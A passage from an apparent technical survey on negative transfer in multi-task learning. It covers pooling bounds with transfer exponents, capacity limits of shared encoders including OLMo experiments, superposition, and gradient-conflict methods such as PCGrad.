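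With $m$ examples of a single task, the lowest excess risk that a method can guarantee is about $m^{-1/(2-\beta)}$. For 10,000 examples this is 0.0001 at $\beta = 1$, 0.0022 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $\beta = 0$, ignoring constants.

### The best achievable rate

Number the tasks by their transfer exponents towards the target, smallest first. Let $n_i$ be the number of examples of task $i$, and let $\bar\rho_k$ be the average exponent of the first $k$ tasks, weighted by their numbers of examples. When no source has an exponent below 1, the lowest excess risk on the target that a fully informed learner can guarantee is, up to constants and logarithms,

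$$\min_k\;(n_1 + \dots + n_k)^{-1/((2-\beta)\,\bar\rho_k)}.$$

The learner pools the $k$ closest tasks and ignores the rest. A larger $k$ adds examples, which lowers the expression, but it also raises the average exponent, which makes each example less useful. The best $k$ balances the two effects. Replacing the average exponent with the largest one changes the minimum only by logarithmic factors. So once the learner has chosen the best $k$ in this setting, the dependence on the largest exponent, which Ramesh and Chaudhari thought might be pessimistic, makes little difference.

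A learner needs surprisingly little information to reach this rate. It is enough to know the order of the tasks, without the exponents themselves or $\beta$. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a simple procedure:

1. For each $k$, pool the $k$ closest datasets and find the lowest training error.
2. Keep every classifier whose error is too close to the lowest for the data to rule it out.
3. Return any classifier that survives for every $k$.

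The shared best classifier very probably survives every round, so the procedure very probably has a classifier to return. Any classifier it returns has also passed the test at the best $k$, even though the learner never identifies which $k$ is best.

The order of the tasks need not be exactly right. It does no harm to misorder the tasks that belong in the pool among themselves, or those that belong outside it. Swapping two tasks with nearly equal exponents also matters little. Background knowledge sometimes gives a rough order. For example, if the data drift over time, recent datasets are probably closer to the target than old ones.

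### When pooling everything works

Without an order, the obvious choice is to pool all the data. Suppose $m$ of the $M$ pooled examples come from close tasks with an exponent of 1. The pooled classifier has an average excess risk of about $M^{-1/(2-\beta)}$, which adds up to $M^{(1-\beta)/(2-\beta)}$ over all $M$ examples. In the worst case, all of this excess falls on the close tasks. The guarantee for the target is therefore about

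$$\frac{M^{(1-\beta)/(2-\beta)}}{m}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is $1/m$, however many distant tasks are in the pool. Pooling is then nearly optimal for every target at once. Distant tasks weaken the guarantee at lower values of $\beta$. The table assumes that the target and 99 close sources have 100 examples each, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Data used | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0$ |
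|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.1 |
| 100 close tasks | 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 0.01 |
| The same, plus 900 distant tasks | 0.0001 | 0.0046 | 0.032 |
| The same, plus 99,900 distant tasks | 0.0001 | 0.022 | 0.32 |

With 900 distant tasks, pooling still has a much better guarantee than training on the target's data alone. In general, if a fixed share of the examples comes from close tasks, pooling achieves the best rate up to a constant, which grows as that share shrinks.

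These figures are upper bounds, but a version of one of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples shows how real harm can also occur. There are two inputs, A and B, and only the correct label for B is unknown. The target has 100 examples. Half of its inputs are B, and their labels are right 75% of the time. A classifier trained on these examples alone chooses the wrong label for B about once in 10,000 attempts.

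We now add a source with 80,000 examples, all of them B, whose labels are right 50.03% of the time. The source has the same best classifier as the target. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by only about 25 in the target's data, while chance typically shifts the difference between right and wrong labels in the source's data by about 280. A classifier trained on the pooled data therefore chooses the wrong label about 40% of the time. A wrong choice lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points on the target and only 0.06 points on the source.

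The best combination for a target can therefore leave out a task that has the same best classifier, and it can differ between targets. The paper's theorem states that the expected excess risk after pooling is at least 1/4 in such a case. Its proof shows only that the pooled classifier makes this 25-point mistake with at least some constant probability, which is a slightly weaker result.

### How informative tasks can hide among noisy ones

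The main theorem concerns methods that use all the datasets but have no other information about the tasks. It applies when $\beta$ is below 1, each source has fewer than $2/\beta - 1$ examples, and there are enough sources. For every such method, some collection of tasks makes its expected excess risk at least a constant times $n_0^{-1/(2-\beta)}$, where $n_0$ is the number of target examples. The target's own data would give the same rate, so the method cannot guarantee a better one by using more sources. If the target has no examples, the error never falls below a constant. A method that is given the order of the tasks can reach any desired accuracy on the same collections with enough sources.

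This result also applies to a learner that calculates affinity scores from the tasks' data, because that learner still uses only the data.

The proof again uses two inputs, A and B, and only B's label is unknown. A few sources are informative, and all their examples are B with the correct label. Most sources are noisy: B is rare in their data, and its label is correct only slightly more than half the time. Anyone who could identify one informative source would learn B's label from a single example.

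A learner who cannot do this might look for datasets in which every example is B and has the same label. Every informative source produces such a dataset, always with the right label. But noisy sources also produce some by chance, and about half of those have the wrong label.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that there are 10 informative sources and a million noisy ones, with five examples each, and that the noisy sources contain only B, with labels set by coin flips. About 31,250 noisy datasets will have five right labels, and about as many will have five wrong ones. Chance typically makes these two counts differ by about 250, so the 10 extra datasets from the informative sources cannot be detected. Counting all the labels does not help either, because the informative sources add only 50 right labels, while the numbers of right and wrong labels among the other five million typically differ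 by about 2,200.

More examples per source would reveal which sources are informative. With 30 examples each, even a billion noisy sources would produce only about one dataset with all 30 labels right and one with all 30 wrong, so the ten informative datasets would stand out. The number of noisy sources has to grow exponentially with the number of examples per source to keep the informative ones hidden.

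The limit of $2/\beta - 1$ has a related cause. As the number $N'$ of noisy sources grows, their labels must become more random, or the overall count would reveal the answer. When $\beta$ is above 0, the noise condition allows nearly random labels only on rare inputs, so B must become rarer too. The number of noisy datasets that look informative by chance is then roughly proportional to

$$N'^{\,1-n\beta/(2-\beta)},$$

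where $n$ is the number of examples per source. It grows with $N'$ only if $n$ is below $2/\beta - 1$.

These restrictions are severe. At $\beta = 0.5$, the theorem covers only sources with one or two examples, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it covers only those with at most 18. The number of tasks is even less realistic. With $\beta = 0.5$ and two examples per source, the constants in the proof require around $10^{35}$ noisy sources to hide 16 informative ones. A sharper proof might need far fewer noisy sources, but the argument relies on informative tasks being a tiny minority.

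### More data per task

Hanneke and Kpotufe left open whether larger datasets would let a learner compare and rank the tasks. Hanneke and Xu proved in *When More Data Doesn't Help* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that larger datasets do not always help. Their theorem holds for any number of examples per task when $\beta$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

They removed the limit by making the informative sources noisy as well. In the earlier construction, these sources had perfect labels, so a few dozen examples were enough to identify one. In the new construction, B is only somewhat more common in a "fair" source's data than in a noisy source's, and the labels are only somewhat more reliable. As the datasets grow, the construction adds more sources and moves the labels of both kinds closer to random, so that the evidence in the whole collection never becomes decisive.

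The theorem needs at least $n^{n\beta/(1-\beta)}$ sources with $n$ examples each. With $N$ sources, no method that uses only the data can guarantee an excess risk below the order of

$$(n\sqrt N)^{-1/(2-\beta)}.$$

For $\beta = 0.5$ and $n = 10$ examples per source, the theorem requires ten billion sources, of which about 4.6 million are fair. The limit is then about 0.0001, ignoring constants, while a learner that knows which sources are fair can guarantee about 0.000008. With 100 examples per source, the theorem requires $10^{200}$ sources.

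This limit still falls as $N$ grows, so the new theorem is weaker than the old one in one respect. It shows that methods using only the data cannot match an informed learner, but it leaves open the possibility that more tasks help. When $N$ is the minimum the theorem requires, pooling the data from all tasks comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit.

But pooling is not always the best such method. Suppose one source has 1,000 examples with 90% of the labels correct, and 10,000 other sources of the same size have random labels, each with a 50% chance of being correct. The good source contributes 800 more correct labels than wrong ones, but the random imbalance in the other data is about 3,200, so pooling often gets the answer wrong. Hanneke and Xu analyse a method that tests each dataset separately and keeps only the classifiers that no dataset rules out. The random datasets rule out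 neither answer, and the good one rules out the wrong answer. In this example the data show which source to use because the good source is so different from the rest.

### Assumptions that make it possible

These negative results all describe worst cases, and the known worst cases require a number of tasks exponential in the number of examples per task. With few tasks, the possible loss from pooling is smaller. If all tasks have equally many examples and no exponent is below 1, the guarantee for pooling $N$ tasks is worse than the best achievable rate by a factor of at most $N^{(1-\beta)/(2-\beta)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 20 tasks, that factor is 4.5 at $\beta = 0$ and 2.7 at $\beta = 0.5$. A factor of 4.5 can still matter in practice, because at $\beta = 0$ a perfect combination of 20 equally useful tasks could improve on the target's own data by at most the same factor.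 Hanneke and Xu leave open what happens between a handful of tasks and exponentially many.

Other positive results assume that most tasks resemble one another. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, start with the simplest case, in which each of $T$ tasks is to estimate an unknown average from $n$ readings with noise of variance 1. All but a share $\varepsilon$ of the true averages lie within $\delta$ of a common centre, and the rest can be anywhere. The learner knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $\delta$. Their method chooses the estimates $\theta_t$ and a centre $\theta$ to minimise

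$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t(\theta_t) + \lambda\,|\theta_t - \theta|\right],$$

where $f_t$ is half the mean squared distance between $\theta_t$ and the readings of task $t$. The penalty pulls each estimate towards the centre, but never by more than $\lambda$. A task whose own average lies within $\lambda$ of the centre gets the centre as its estimate. A task further away keeps an estimate close to its own data, and it has only a limited influence on where the centre lies.

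Up to logarithms, the average squared error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{Tn} + \min\left(\delta^2, \frac1n\right) + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}.$$

The first term is the error of pooling identical tasks. The second is the error added by differences between the tasks, which never exceeds $1/n$, the error of separate estimation. The third is the error added by not knowing which tasks are outliers. Duan and Wang also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it is given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

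For 100 tasks with 100 readings each, separate estimation has an error of 0.01. If 5% of the tasks are outliers and the others lie within 0.02 of the centre, the expression above comes to 0.001. Plain pooling is much more sensitive to outliers. A single outlier at a distance of 20 shifts the pooled average by 0.2, which gives every other task a squared error of 0.04.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. As the share of outliers approaches 1, the third term approaches $1/n$ and the gain over separate estimation disappears. The impossibility proofs concern such cases, in which good tasks are a small minority.

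However, the hidden constants are large. In the example, the value of $\lambda$ in the theorem is at least 2.2, which is 22 times the typical error of a task's own average. With a penalty this large, the method could move an estimate far from the truth before the protection against harm took effect. For the regression version, Duan and Wang suggest choosing the constant in $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which tests different values on held-out data. That version also requires each task to have considerably more examples than coefficients.

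Even when a method adapts well, the learner cannot tell from the data how much the method improved on separate estimation. The data can determine $\delta$ only to within about $1/\sqrt n$, so any estimate of the error is uncertain by about $1/n$, which is as large as the entire error of separate estimation.

In *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, Tian, Gu and Feng (2023) assume that tasks have similar representations rather than similar coefficients. Each task's $p$ coefficients depend on $r$ features, which are similar but not identical across tasks. A number $h$ measures how far any task's features lie from a common set, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the tasks can be arbitrary outliers. They analyse a fast spectral method and a slower penalised fit. Neither requires $h$ as an input, and both do at least as well as separate training, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

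The table applies their formulas to 100 tasks with $p = 1000$, $r = 5$, $h = 0$ and 10,000 examples each. It gives the distance between the estimated and true coefficients for the worst task that is not an outlier, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | No outliers | One outlier in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| Spectral method | 0.093 | 0.316 |
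| Penalised fit | 0.208 | 0.243 |
| Lower bound for any method | 0.093 | 0.094 |

Without outliers, the spectral method matches the lower bound, and its guarantee is better than that of separate training until $h$ reaches about 0.22. A single outlier removes this guaranteed advantage entirely, while the penalised fit has a smaller advantage but keeps most of it. The outlier barely changes the lower bound, so a better method may exist, or the true limit may be higher than the bound.

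## How a network of fixed width divides itself among tasks

The limits in the previous section arise because the learner does not know how its tasks are related. A shared encoder that is too narrow also hurts some tasks, even with unlimited data and perfect training. In Wu, Zhang and Ré's linear example, ten equally important tasks shared seven columns and had a total error of 3, but nothing determined which tasks suffered. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured capacity by the encoder's width and worked out which tasks suffer when some are more common than others.

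### Which features a narrow encoder retains

The model is a mixture of linear regression tasks. Task $k$ supplies a share $\pi_k$ of the training examples. Its correct outputs depend only on the input's components along certain directions, called the task's features. The strength $\lambda_{k,j}$ of task $k$'s feature $j$ is the variance it contributes to the outputs. The tasks share an encoder of width $N$, which reduces the input to $N$ numbers, and each task has its own linear head. The features of different tasks are at right angles, so one task's features are of no use for another.

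Three steps lead to the best encoder:

1. For a fixed encoder, the best head for each task is a least-squares fit. The error that remains is the total strength of the features that the encoder has discarded.
2. Each task counts in proportion to its frequency. Retaining feature $j$ of task $k$ therefore lowers the total error by $u_{k,j} = \pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$, which Huang and colleagues call the feature's utility.
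3. The encoder could also retain mixtures of features. But by a classical theorem about eigenvalues, no choice of $N$ directions lowers the error by more than the sum of the $N$ largest utilities.

An encoder of width $N$ therefore does best by retaining the $N$ features with the highest utility.

For example, suppose three tasks have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each has three features with strengths 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The utilities are:

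| Task | Frequency | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.067 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.011 |

At width 3, the encoder retains two features of task A, one of task B, and none of the rare task C. At width 4, it also retains C's first feature. A network of width 3 trained on C alone would learn it completely. The next table gives the share of each task's output variance that the joint network does not explain.

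| Width | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 27% | 100% |
| 4 | 8% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 8% | 8% | 27% |
| 6 | 0% | 8% | 27% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The tasks compete in the strict sense, because giving task C more weight only moves the loss to another task. With task frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an encoder of width 3 keeps the first feature of every task, but the unexplained share for task A rises from 8% to 27%.

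Related tasks compete less. If two tasks use the same feature, its utility is the sum of its utilities for the two tasks. Suppose C's first feature were also B's second feature. With the original frequencies, its utility would be 0.175, enough to displace A's second feature in a network of width 3. The unexplained share would fall from 27% to 8% for B and from 100% to 27% for C, but rise from 8% to 27% for A.

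Huang and colleagues checked the theorem by training such networks on 32 tasks. When every task had a single feature, the network learned the $k$-th most common task once its width reached about $k$. Training for up to ten times as long did not lower the loss further. When the rarer tasks also had more features of substantial strength, frequency alone no longer predicted the order in which the network learned features. As width increased, it learned the rarest task's third feature before some features of more common tasks, as that feature's utility implied.

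### How frequent tasks overwrite rare ones

The theorem describes the best encoder but not how training reaches it. Between examples of a rare task, updates from frequent tasks can undo what the network learned about the rare one.

The simplest case is an encoder with one direction and two tasks, each with one feature of strength 1. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the encoder's direction and the common task's feature. A training step of size $\eta$ changes $\theta$ by about $-\eta\sin 2\theta$ on the common task and $+\eta\sin 2\theta$ on the rare task. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 and nine common steps follow each rare one. While the angle is small, the rare step multiplies it by 1.02 and the nine common steps together multiply it by 0.83. Each cycle of ten steps therefore shrinks the angle by 15%, and after ten cycles a fifth of it remains.

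In a wider encoder, the outcome depends on the weakest feature of the frequent tasks that the encoder retains. Let $\mu_N$ be the utility of that feature and $u_r$ the utility of the rare task's feature. Turning the encoder from the first towards the second by an angle $\theta$ changes the total loss by

$$(\mu_N - u_r)\sin^2\theta.$$

If $\mu_N$ is larger than $u_r$, the loss rises and later training reverses the change to the encoder, but if $u_r$ is larger, the loss falls and the rare feature stays. In the example, tasks A and B have three features with utilities of at least 0.15, which fill three directions before C's first feature, with a utility of 0.1. Their fourth feature has a utility of only 0.075, so C's first feature is learned at width 4, as the theorem predicts.

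Huang and colleagues also proved that the combined update from the frequent tasks has a size of at most

$$2\sqrt{u_{\max}\,\delta},$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the highest utility among their features and $\delta$ is their remaining error, weighted by frequency. With $u_{\max} = 0.6$, the limit is 0.49 when the remaining error is 0.1 and 0.049 when it is 0.001. Once the frequent tasks have little left to learn, they barely move the encoder, and the rare task can keep what it gains.

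A large remaining error does not always produce large updates. If a narrow encoder has settled on the best features for the frequent tasks, their average update is zero, however much error remains. The frequent tasks still overwrite the rare task because any step towards it makes their updates pull the encoder back. This pull is stronger when $\mu_N$ is larger, as it is in narrow networks.

To separate the effect of forgetting from that of frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a number of steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's long-run frequency the same. The longer the gap, the less the network had learned of the rare task by the end of training, and learning fell much more steeply in narrow networks. With a gap of 1,280 steps, small networks learned something each time the task appeared and forgot it before the task appeared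 again, while larger ones kept adding to what they had learned.

The best encoder in this model depends only on frequency and strength, so the gaps did not change it. The extra harm therefore belongs to the optimisation term of the first section's decomposition, even though a wider network reduces it. Spreading the rare examples more evenly would also reduce the harm, without enlarging the network.

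### The OLMo experiments

Fits to language model losses also suggest that small models have a limit that more data cannot remove. These fits usually include a term $A/P^{\alpha}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters, and this term remains even with unlimited data. With the exponent of 0.46 that Huang and colleagues use, the term is 2.9 times as large for a model with a tenth of the parameters. But the total loss does not show which tasks account for the difference.

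To find out, they trained language models of the open OLMo design in five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into this text, at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The models' internal representations ranged in width from 64 to 4,096.

Both tasks use 100 randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each example is two tokens followed by a label indicating whether the first has the smaller value. In the modular-addition task, each example is three tokens, and the third token's value is the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if that sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 examples, half reserved for testing. To do well on the test examples, a model has to work out the hidden values rather than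 memorise answers.

Larger models learned much rarer versions of both tasks and were more accurate on the test examples. On modular addition, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies went beyond memorising the training examples. As in the linear model, inserting the same total number of examples in larger, less frequent groups raised the loss on the comparison task.

A shortage of dimensions does not obviously explain why the small models failed. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the hidden order occupied a single direction in the first layer. When Huang and colleagues replaced the model's activity along that direction with activity from another example, its answer changed as predicted 96% of the time. The model with 20 million parameters has 192 dimensions, so it could represent this direction, though doing so might make its predictions of ordinary text somewhat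 worse.

For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, the gradient from ordinary text had a cosine similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 with the gradient from the comparison task in the 20-million-parameter model. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity was 0.00008 ± 0.02.

This shows that the two gradients overlap more in the small model, but not that they oppose each other. Gradients conflict when their similarity is negative. At a similarity of 0.10, a small step on ordinary text would slightly reduce the loss on the comparison task. Huang and colleagues attribute the overlap to random collisions, and the similarity did swing widely between batches. Geometry alone explains part of the difference in these swings between the two models, because random directions in $n$ dimensions have similarities of about $1/\sqrt n$, and each first-layer neuron has 192 input weights in the smaller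 model but 2,048 in the larger one.

The language-model experiments compare model sizes and task frequencies but have no single-task baseline, so they do not measure negative transfer directly. At the lowest frequency, a model received only about 5,000 examples of the task during the whole run. Some of the small models might have learned it with longer training, so the experiments do not test the linear model's prediction for unlimited data. Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several complementary explanations of why size helps.

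### A budget of bits

Width is an imperfect measure of capacity in a nonlinear network, so Khan limits the representation $Z$ to $C$ bits of information about the input $X$ and asks how much information $Z$ can contain about all the labels.

Let $H(Y_t)$ be the entropy of task $t$'s label, and $H(Y_t\mid Z)$ the average number of bits that someone who knows $Z$ still needs to specify it. The difference, $I(Z;Y_t)$, is the predictive information that the representation has about the task. The redundancy among the labels is the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately:

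$$\mathrm{TC}(Y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(Y_t) - H(Y_1,\dots,Y_T).$$

It is zero when the labels are independent. The bound follows in three steps:

1. The total predictive information is $\sum_t H(Y_t) - \sum_t H(Y_t\mid Z)$.
2. By the definition of redundancy, each of these sums equals a joint entropy plus a redundancy. The total is therefore $I(Z;Y_1,\dots,Y_T) + \mathrm{TC}(Y) - \mathrm{TC}(Y\mid Z)$.
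3. The last redundancy cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only raise the total. Since $Z$ depends only on $X$, it also cannot contain more information about the labels than about $X$, which is at most $C$ bits.

Together, these steps give

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Z;Y_t) \le C + \mathrm{TC}(Y).$$

If ten tasks have independent, balanced yes-or-no labels that the input fully determines, each label has one bit of entropy and the redundancy is zero. A five-bit representation therefore has at most five bits of predictive information in total. It could store five of the labels perfectly and leave the other five at chance, for an average error rate of 25%. Spreading the information evenly could lower the average error rate, but only to 11% at best.

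Now suppose that all ten labels are identical. Their separate entropies add up to ten bits, but their joint entropy is only one bit, so the redundancy is nine bits. With five bits of capacity, the bound is 14 bits. The true maximum is ten bits, because each label has only one bit to predict, and a one-bit representation is enough to reach that maximum.

For $T$ tasks that need $b$ bits each, a redundancy of at most $\tau$ bits lowers the first section's minimum capacity from $Tb$ to no less than $Tb-\tau$. Khan concludes that if $\tau$ stays fixed, capacity must still grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

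However, the bound assumes that one representation has to contain the answers to every task for the same input. In much joint training, each input belongs to a single task. If the encoder also receives the task's identity, it can pass on only the label that the task requires, so ten independent yes-or-no tasks need one bit rather than ten. Khan gives a version of the bound for this case that conditions all the quantities on the task's identity.

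The bound also leaves out any benefit from shared data. Whether a photograph shows a dog and whether it was taken outdoors could be independent, so that the two labels have no redundancy. Yet both tasks may need the same edge detectors, which a network can learn more accurately from the data of both. Joint training can therefore need fewer examples when tasks use similar features, even if their labels are not redundant.

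Bits are also hard to measure in a real network. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of distinguishable states depends on the precision of the activations. If each of 192 activations can take 256 distinguishable values, the representation can hold up to 1,536 bits, which is too high a limit to explain why a network fails at ten yes-or-no tasks.

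Khan tests whether groups of similar tasks should have separate adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a fixed network, and uses an adapter's width as a stand-in for its capacity in bits. When one adapter shared by twelve emotion-labelling tasks was widened from 4 to 32, its average AUC fell from 0.744 to 0.682. This does not suggest that the shared adapter's main problem was a lack of capacity.

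### More features than dimensions

Huang and colleagues' encoder can retain only as many features as it has dimensions, but nonlinear networks can exceed this limit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. Linear networks always retained the most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. Networks with ReLU outputs did the same when every feature was always nonzero. When features were usually zero, the ReLU networks stored more features than they had dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

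With two dimensions, the network stored two of five features when all five were always active, four when each was zero 80% of the time, and all five when each was zero 90% of the time.

An example from Shi and colleagues shows how two features can share one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The network stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. One head outputs $h$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with $-h$. Both outputs are correct unless both features are 1, in which case $h$ is 0 and both heads wrongly output 0.

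The total squared error is therefore $2p^2$ on average. Storing the first feature perfectly and always outputting 0 for the second gives an error of $p$. At $p = 0.01$, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so sharing the dimension reduces the error by a factor of 50. Sharing works only with nonlinear heads, because a linear head can explain at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

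Huang and colleagues' theorem assumes linear heads and Gaussian inputs, which make every feature active in every example. These are the least favourable conditions for sharing dimensions. In a network trained on varied tasks, a feature that matters only for chess will seldom be active at the same time as one that matters only for French grammar, so the two can share dimensions with little harm.

The width the network needs depends mainly on how many features are active at once. Suppose that at most $k$ of $d$ features are active for any input. According to results Shi and colleagues review, a suitable encoder needs a width of about $k\log(d/k)$ if a decoder may search for the few active features. If a single linear map must recover them all approximately, the width is roughly $k^2\log d$. For a million features with ten active at once, these expressions come to about 115 and 1,380, ignoring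 constants. Doubling the number of features adds only about 7 and 69 dimensions, respectively.

These results show what is possible but not what training finds. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied the amount of superposition in a toy model similar to that of Elhage and colleagues. They kept the data the same and used a setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights during training. With weak superposition, the network represented the most frequent features and ignored the rest, much as in Huang and colleagues' theorem. With strong superposition, it represented all the features with some overlap, and its loss was lower at the same width.

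In the weak regime, the network learns nothing about a rare task until it is wide enough to include the task's features. In the strong regime, the network represents every task imperfectly, and doubling the width halves the loss from overlap for a wide range of feature frequencies. Frequency still matters, because about $m^2/2$ features can have nearly perpendicular directions in $m$ dimensions (about 524,000 for a width of 1,024), and the rarer features beyond that number overlap more.

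Four families of language models appear to be in the strong regime. Liu and colleagues examined the output layer, where each token has its own direction. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as about $1/m^{0.91}$, close to the toy model's prediction. However, they treated tokens as the features and did not examine the intermediate layers. Shi and colleagues note that the match does not show that superposition causes the loss to fall.

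Superposition can also disrupt training, because an update that strengthens one feature can disturb others that overlap with it (*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, 2026). A small network may therefore have room for a rare task's features and still lose them between examples. This could explain why the smaller OLMo models did not learn a comparison task that needs only one direction.

### What has to grow with the number of tasks

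Superposition weakens the claim that capacity must grow in proportion to the number of tasks, at least when capacity means width. If new tasks add features but the number active at once stays the same, the width needed to store them grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. But when all tasks need answers about the same input, as in Khan's example with ten independent labels, more features are active at once and this advantage disappears.

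Storing features is also easier than computing answers from them. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a layer that determines, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Assuming random feature directions, it calculates how wide the stored representation must be for all the answers to be correct with high probability. For a million features with ten active at once, the formula gives a width of about 1,400, although it is exact only in the limit of many active features. Each of the roughly 500 billion pairs has its own output unit, so the layer has an enormous number of output weights even though the representation is narrow.

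Adler and Shavit, whose result Shi and colleagues also review, give a lower limit on the number of weights. If a network design can answer any list of $T$ such pair questions, in any order, by changing only its weights, those weights must contain at least about $T\log T$ bits. With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, the width must therefore be at least about $\sqrt{T\log T}$, and a known construction comes close to that limit. For a million questions, the limits are about 20 million bits and a width of 4,500, ignoring constants.

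By this measure, doubling the number of tasks slightly more than doubles the number of weights needed but increases the width by only about 45%. The limit applies to a design that has to handle arbitrary lists of questions. A set of tasks with a common structure may need far fewer weights, since the network can reuse the same computation for many of them.

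## Conflicting gradients, and whether they explain the harm

When joint training fails to find good weights, many researchers blame tasks that pull the shared weights in opposing directions, and they have designed training methods to prevent this conflict. In this section, capacity means width or parameter count.

### How gradients conflict

A gradient lists how fast a task's loss rises as each weight increases, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose two tasks share only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and have the losses

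$$L_1 = 2a^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac12(a-2)^2 + \tfrac12 b^2.$$

Task 1 does best at $a=0$ and task 2 at $a=2$, so they disagree about $a$. At $a=b=1$, the gradients are $g_1=(4,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$, and their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert} = \frac{-4}{4\sqrt2} \approx -0.71.$$

Gradients conflict when this number is negative. Ordinary joint training multiplies the summed gradient, $(3,1)$, by a step size and subtracts the result from the weights. A step size of 0.1 moves the weights to $(0.7, 0.9)$. Task 1's loss falls from 2 to 0.98, but task 2's rises from 1 to 1.25.

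Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a correction called PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2 = (4,0)+2(-1,1) = (2,2),$$

$$g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1 = (-1,1)+\tfrac14(4,0) = (0,1).$$

The new sum is $(2,3)$. The table compares the two methods after one step.

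| Method | Step size | Task 1 loss | Task 2 loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | | 2.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| Ordinary sum | 0.1 | 0.980 | 1.250 | 2.230 |
| PCGrad | 0.1 | 1.280 | 0.965 | 2.245 |
| Ordinary sum | 0.3 | 0.020 | 2.050 | 2.070 |
| PCGrad | 0.3 | 0.320 | 1.285 | 1.605 |

With the smaller step, PCGrad helps both tasks but lowers the total loss slightly less than the ordinary step does. It lowers the total much more when the step is larger, because the ordinary step then goes too far down task 1's steep slope.

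Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does damage when it occurs together with a large difference in gradient size and a loss that curves sharply along the step. For two tasks, they proved that when these conditions are strong enough and the step size is large enough, a PCGrad step gives a total loss at least as low as an ordinary step does. With more tasks, the result depends on the order in which PCGrad compares them. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad works well only with a random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

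PCGrad's sum in the example equals $1.25\,g_1 + 3\,g_2$, so the correction gives more weight to the task with the smaller gradient. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proved that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the tasks at each step.

Conflict can also mean that training has succeeded. The total loss in the example is lowest at $a=0.4$ and $b=0$, where the gradients are $(1.6,0)$ and $(-1.6,0)$. At any minimum of a sum of two losses, the gradients on the shared weights cancel, so they are either both zero or exactly opposite, with a cosine of −1. They can both be zero only if no small change to the shared weights would help either task, as in a network with enough capacity to fit both.

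PCGrad stops wherever the gradients are exactly opposite, even if the total loss could still fall. With very small steps from $(1,1)$, it stops near $a=0.70$, where the total is 1.83 instead of the minimum of 1.60. Ordinary training would reach the same point if the two losses had weights of about 0.32 and 0.68.

### Special optimisers against a weighted sum

PCGrad is one of many special optimisers, which adjust the tasks' weights or gradients during training. Loss-balancing methods set the weights using measures such as the size of each loss. GradNorm (2018) scales the tasks' gradients to similar sizes, and MGDA searches for a step that lowers every task's loss.

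The papers that introduced these methods usually reported gains. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, Yu and colleagues found that PCGrad solved all 10 tasks in a small collection and about 70% of the 50 in a larger one. Ordinary joint training solved fewer than half of the tasks in each.

Kurin and colleagues repeated such comparisons on Meta-World and three image benchmarks. They trained on the plain sum of losses with standard techniques from single-task training, such as dropout, a penalty on large weights and, for the robot tasks, better scaling of rewards. No special optimiser consistently beat the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. A run took more than a week with PCGrad and about 15 hours with the plain sum.

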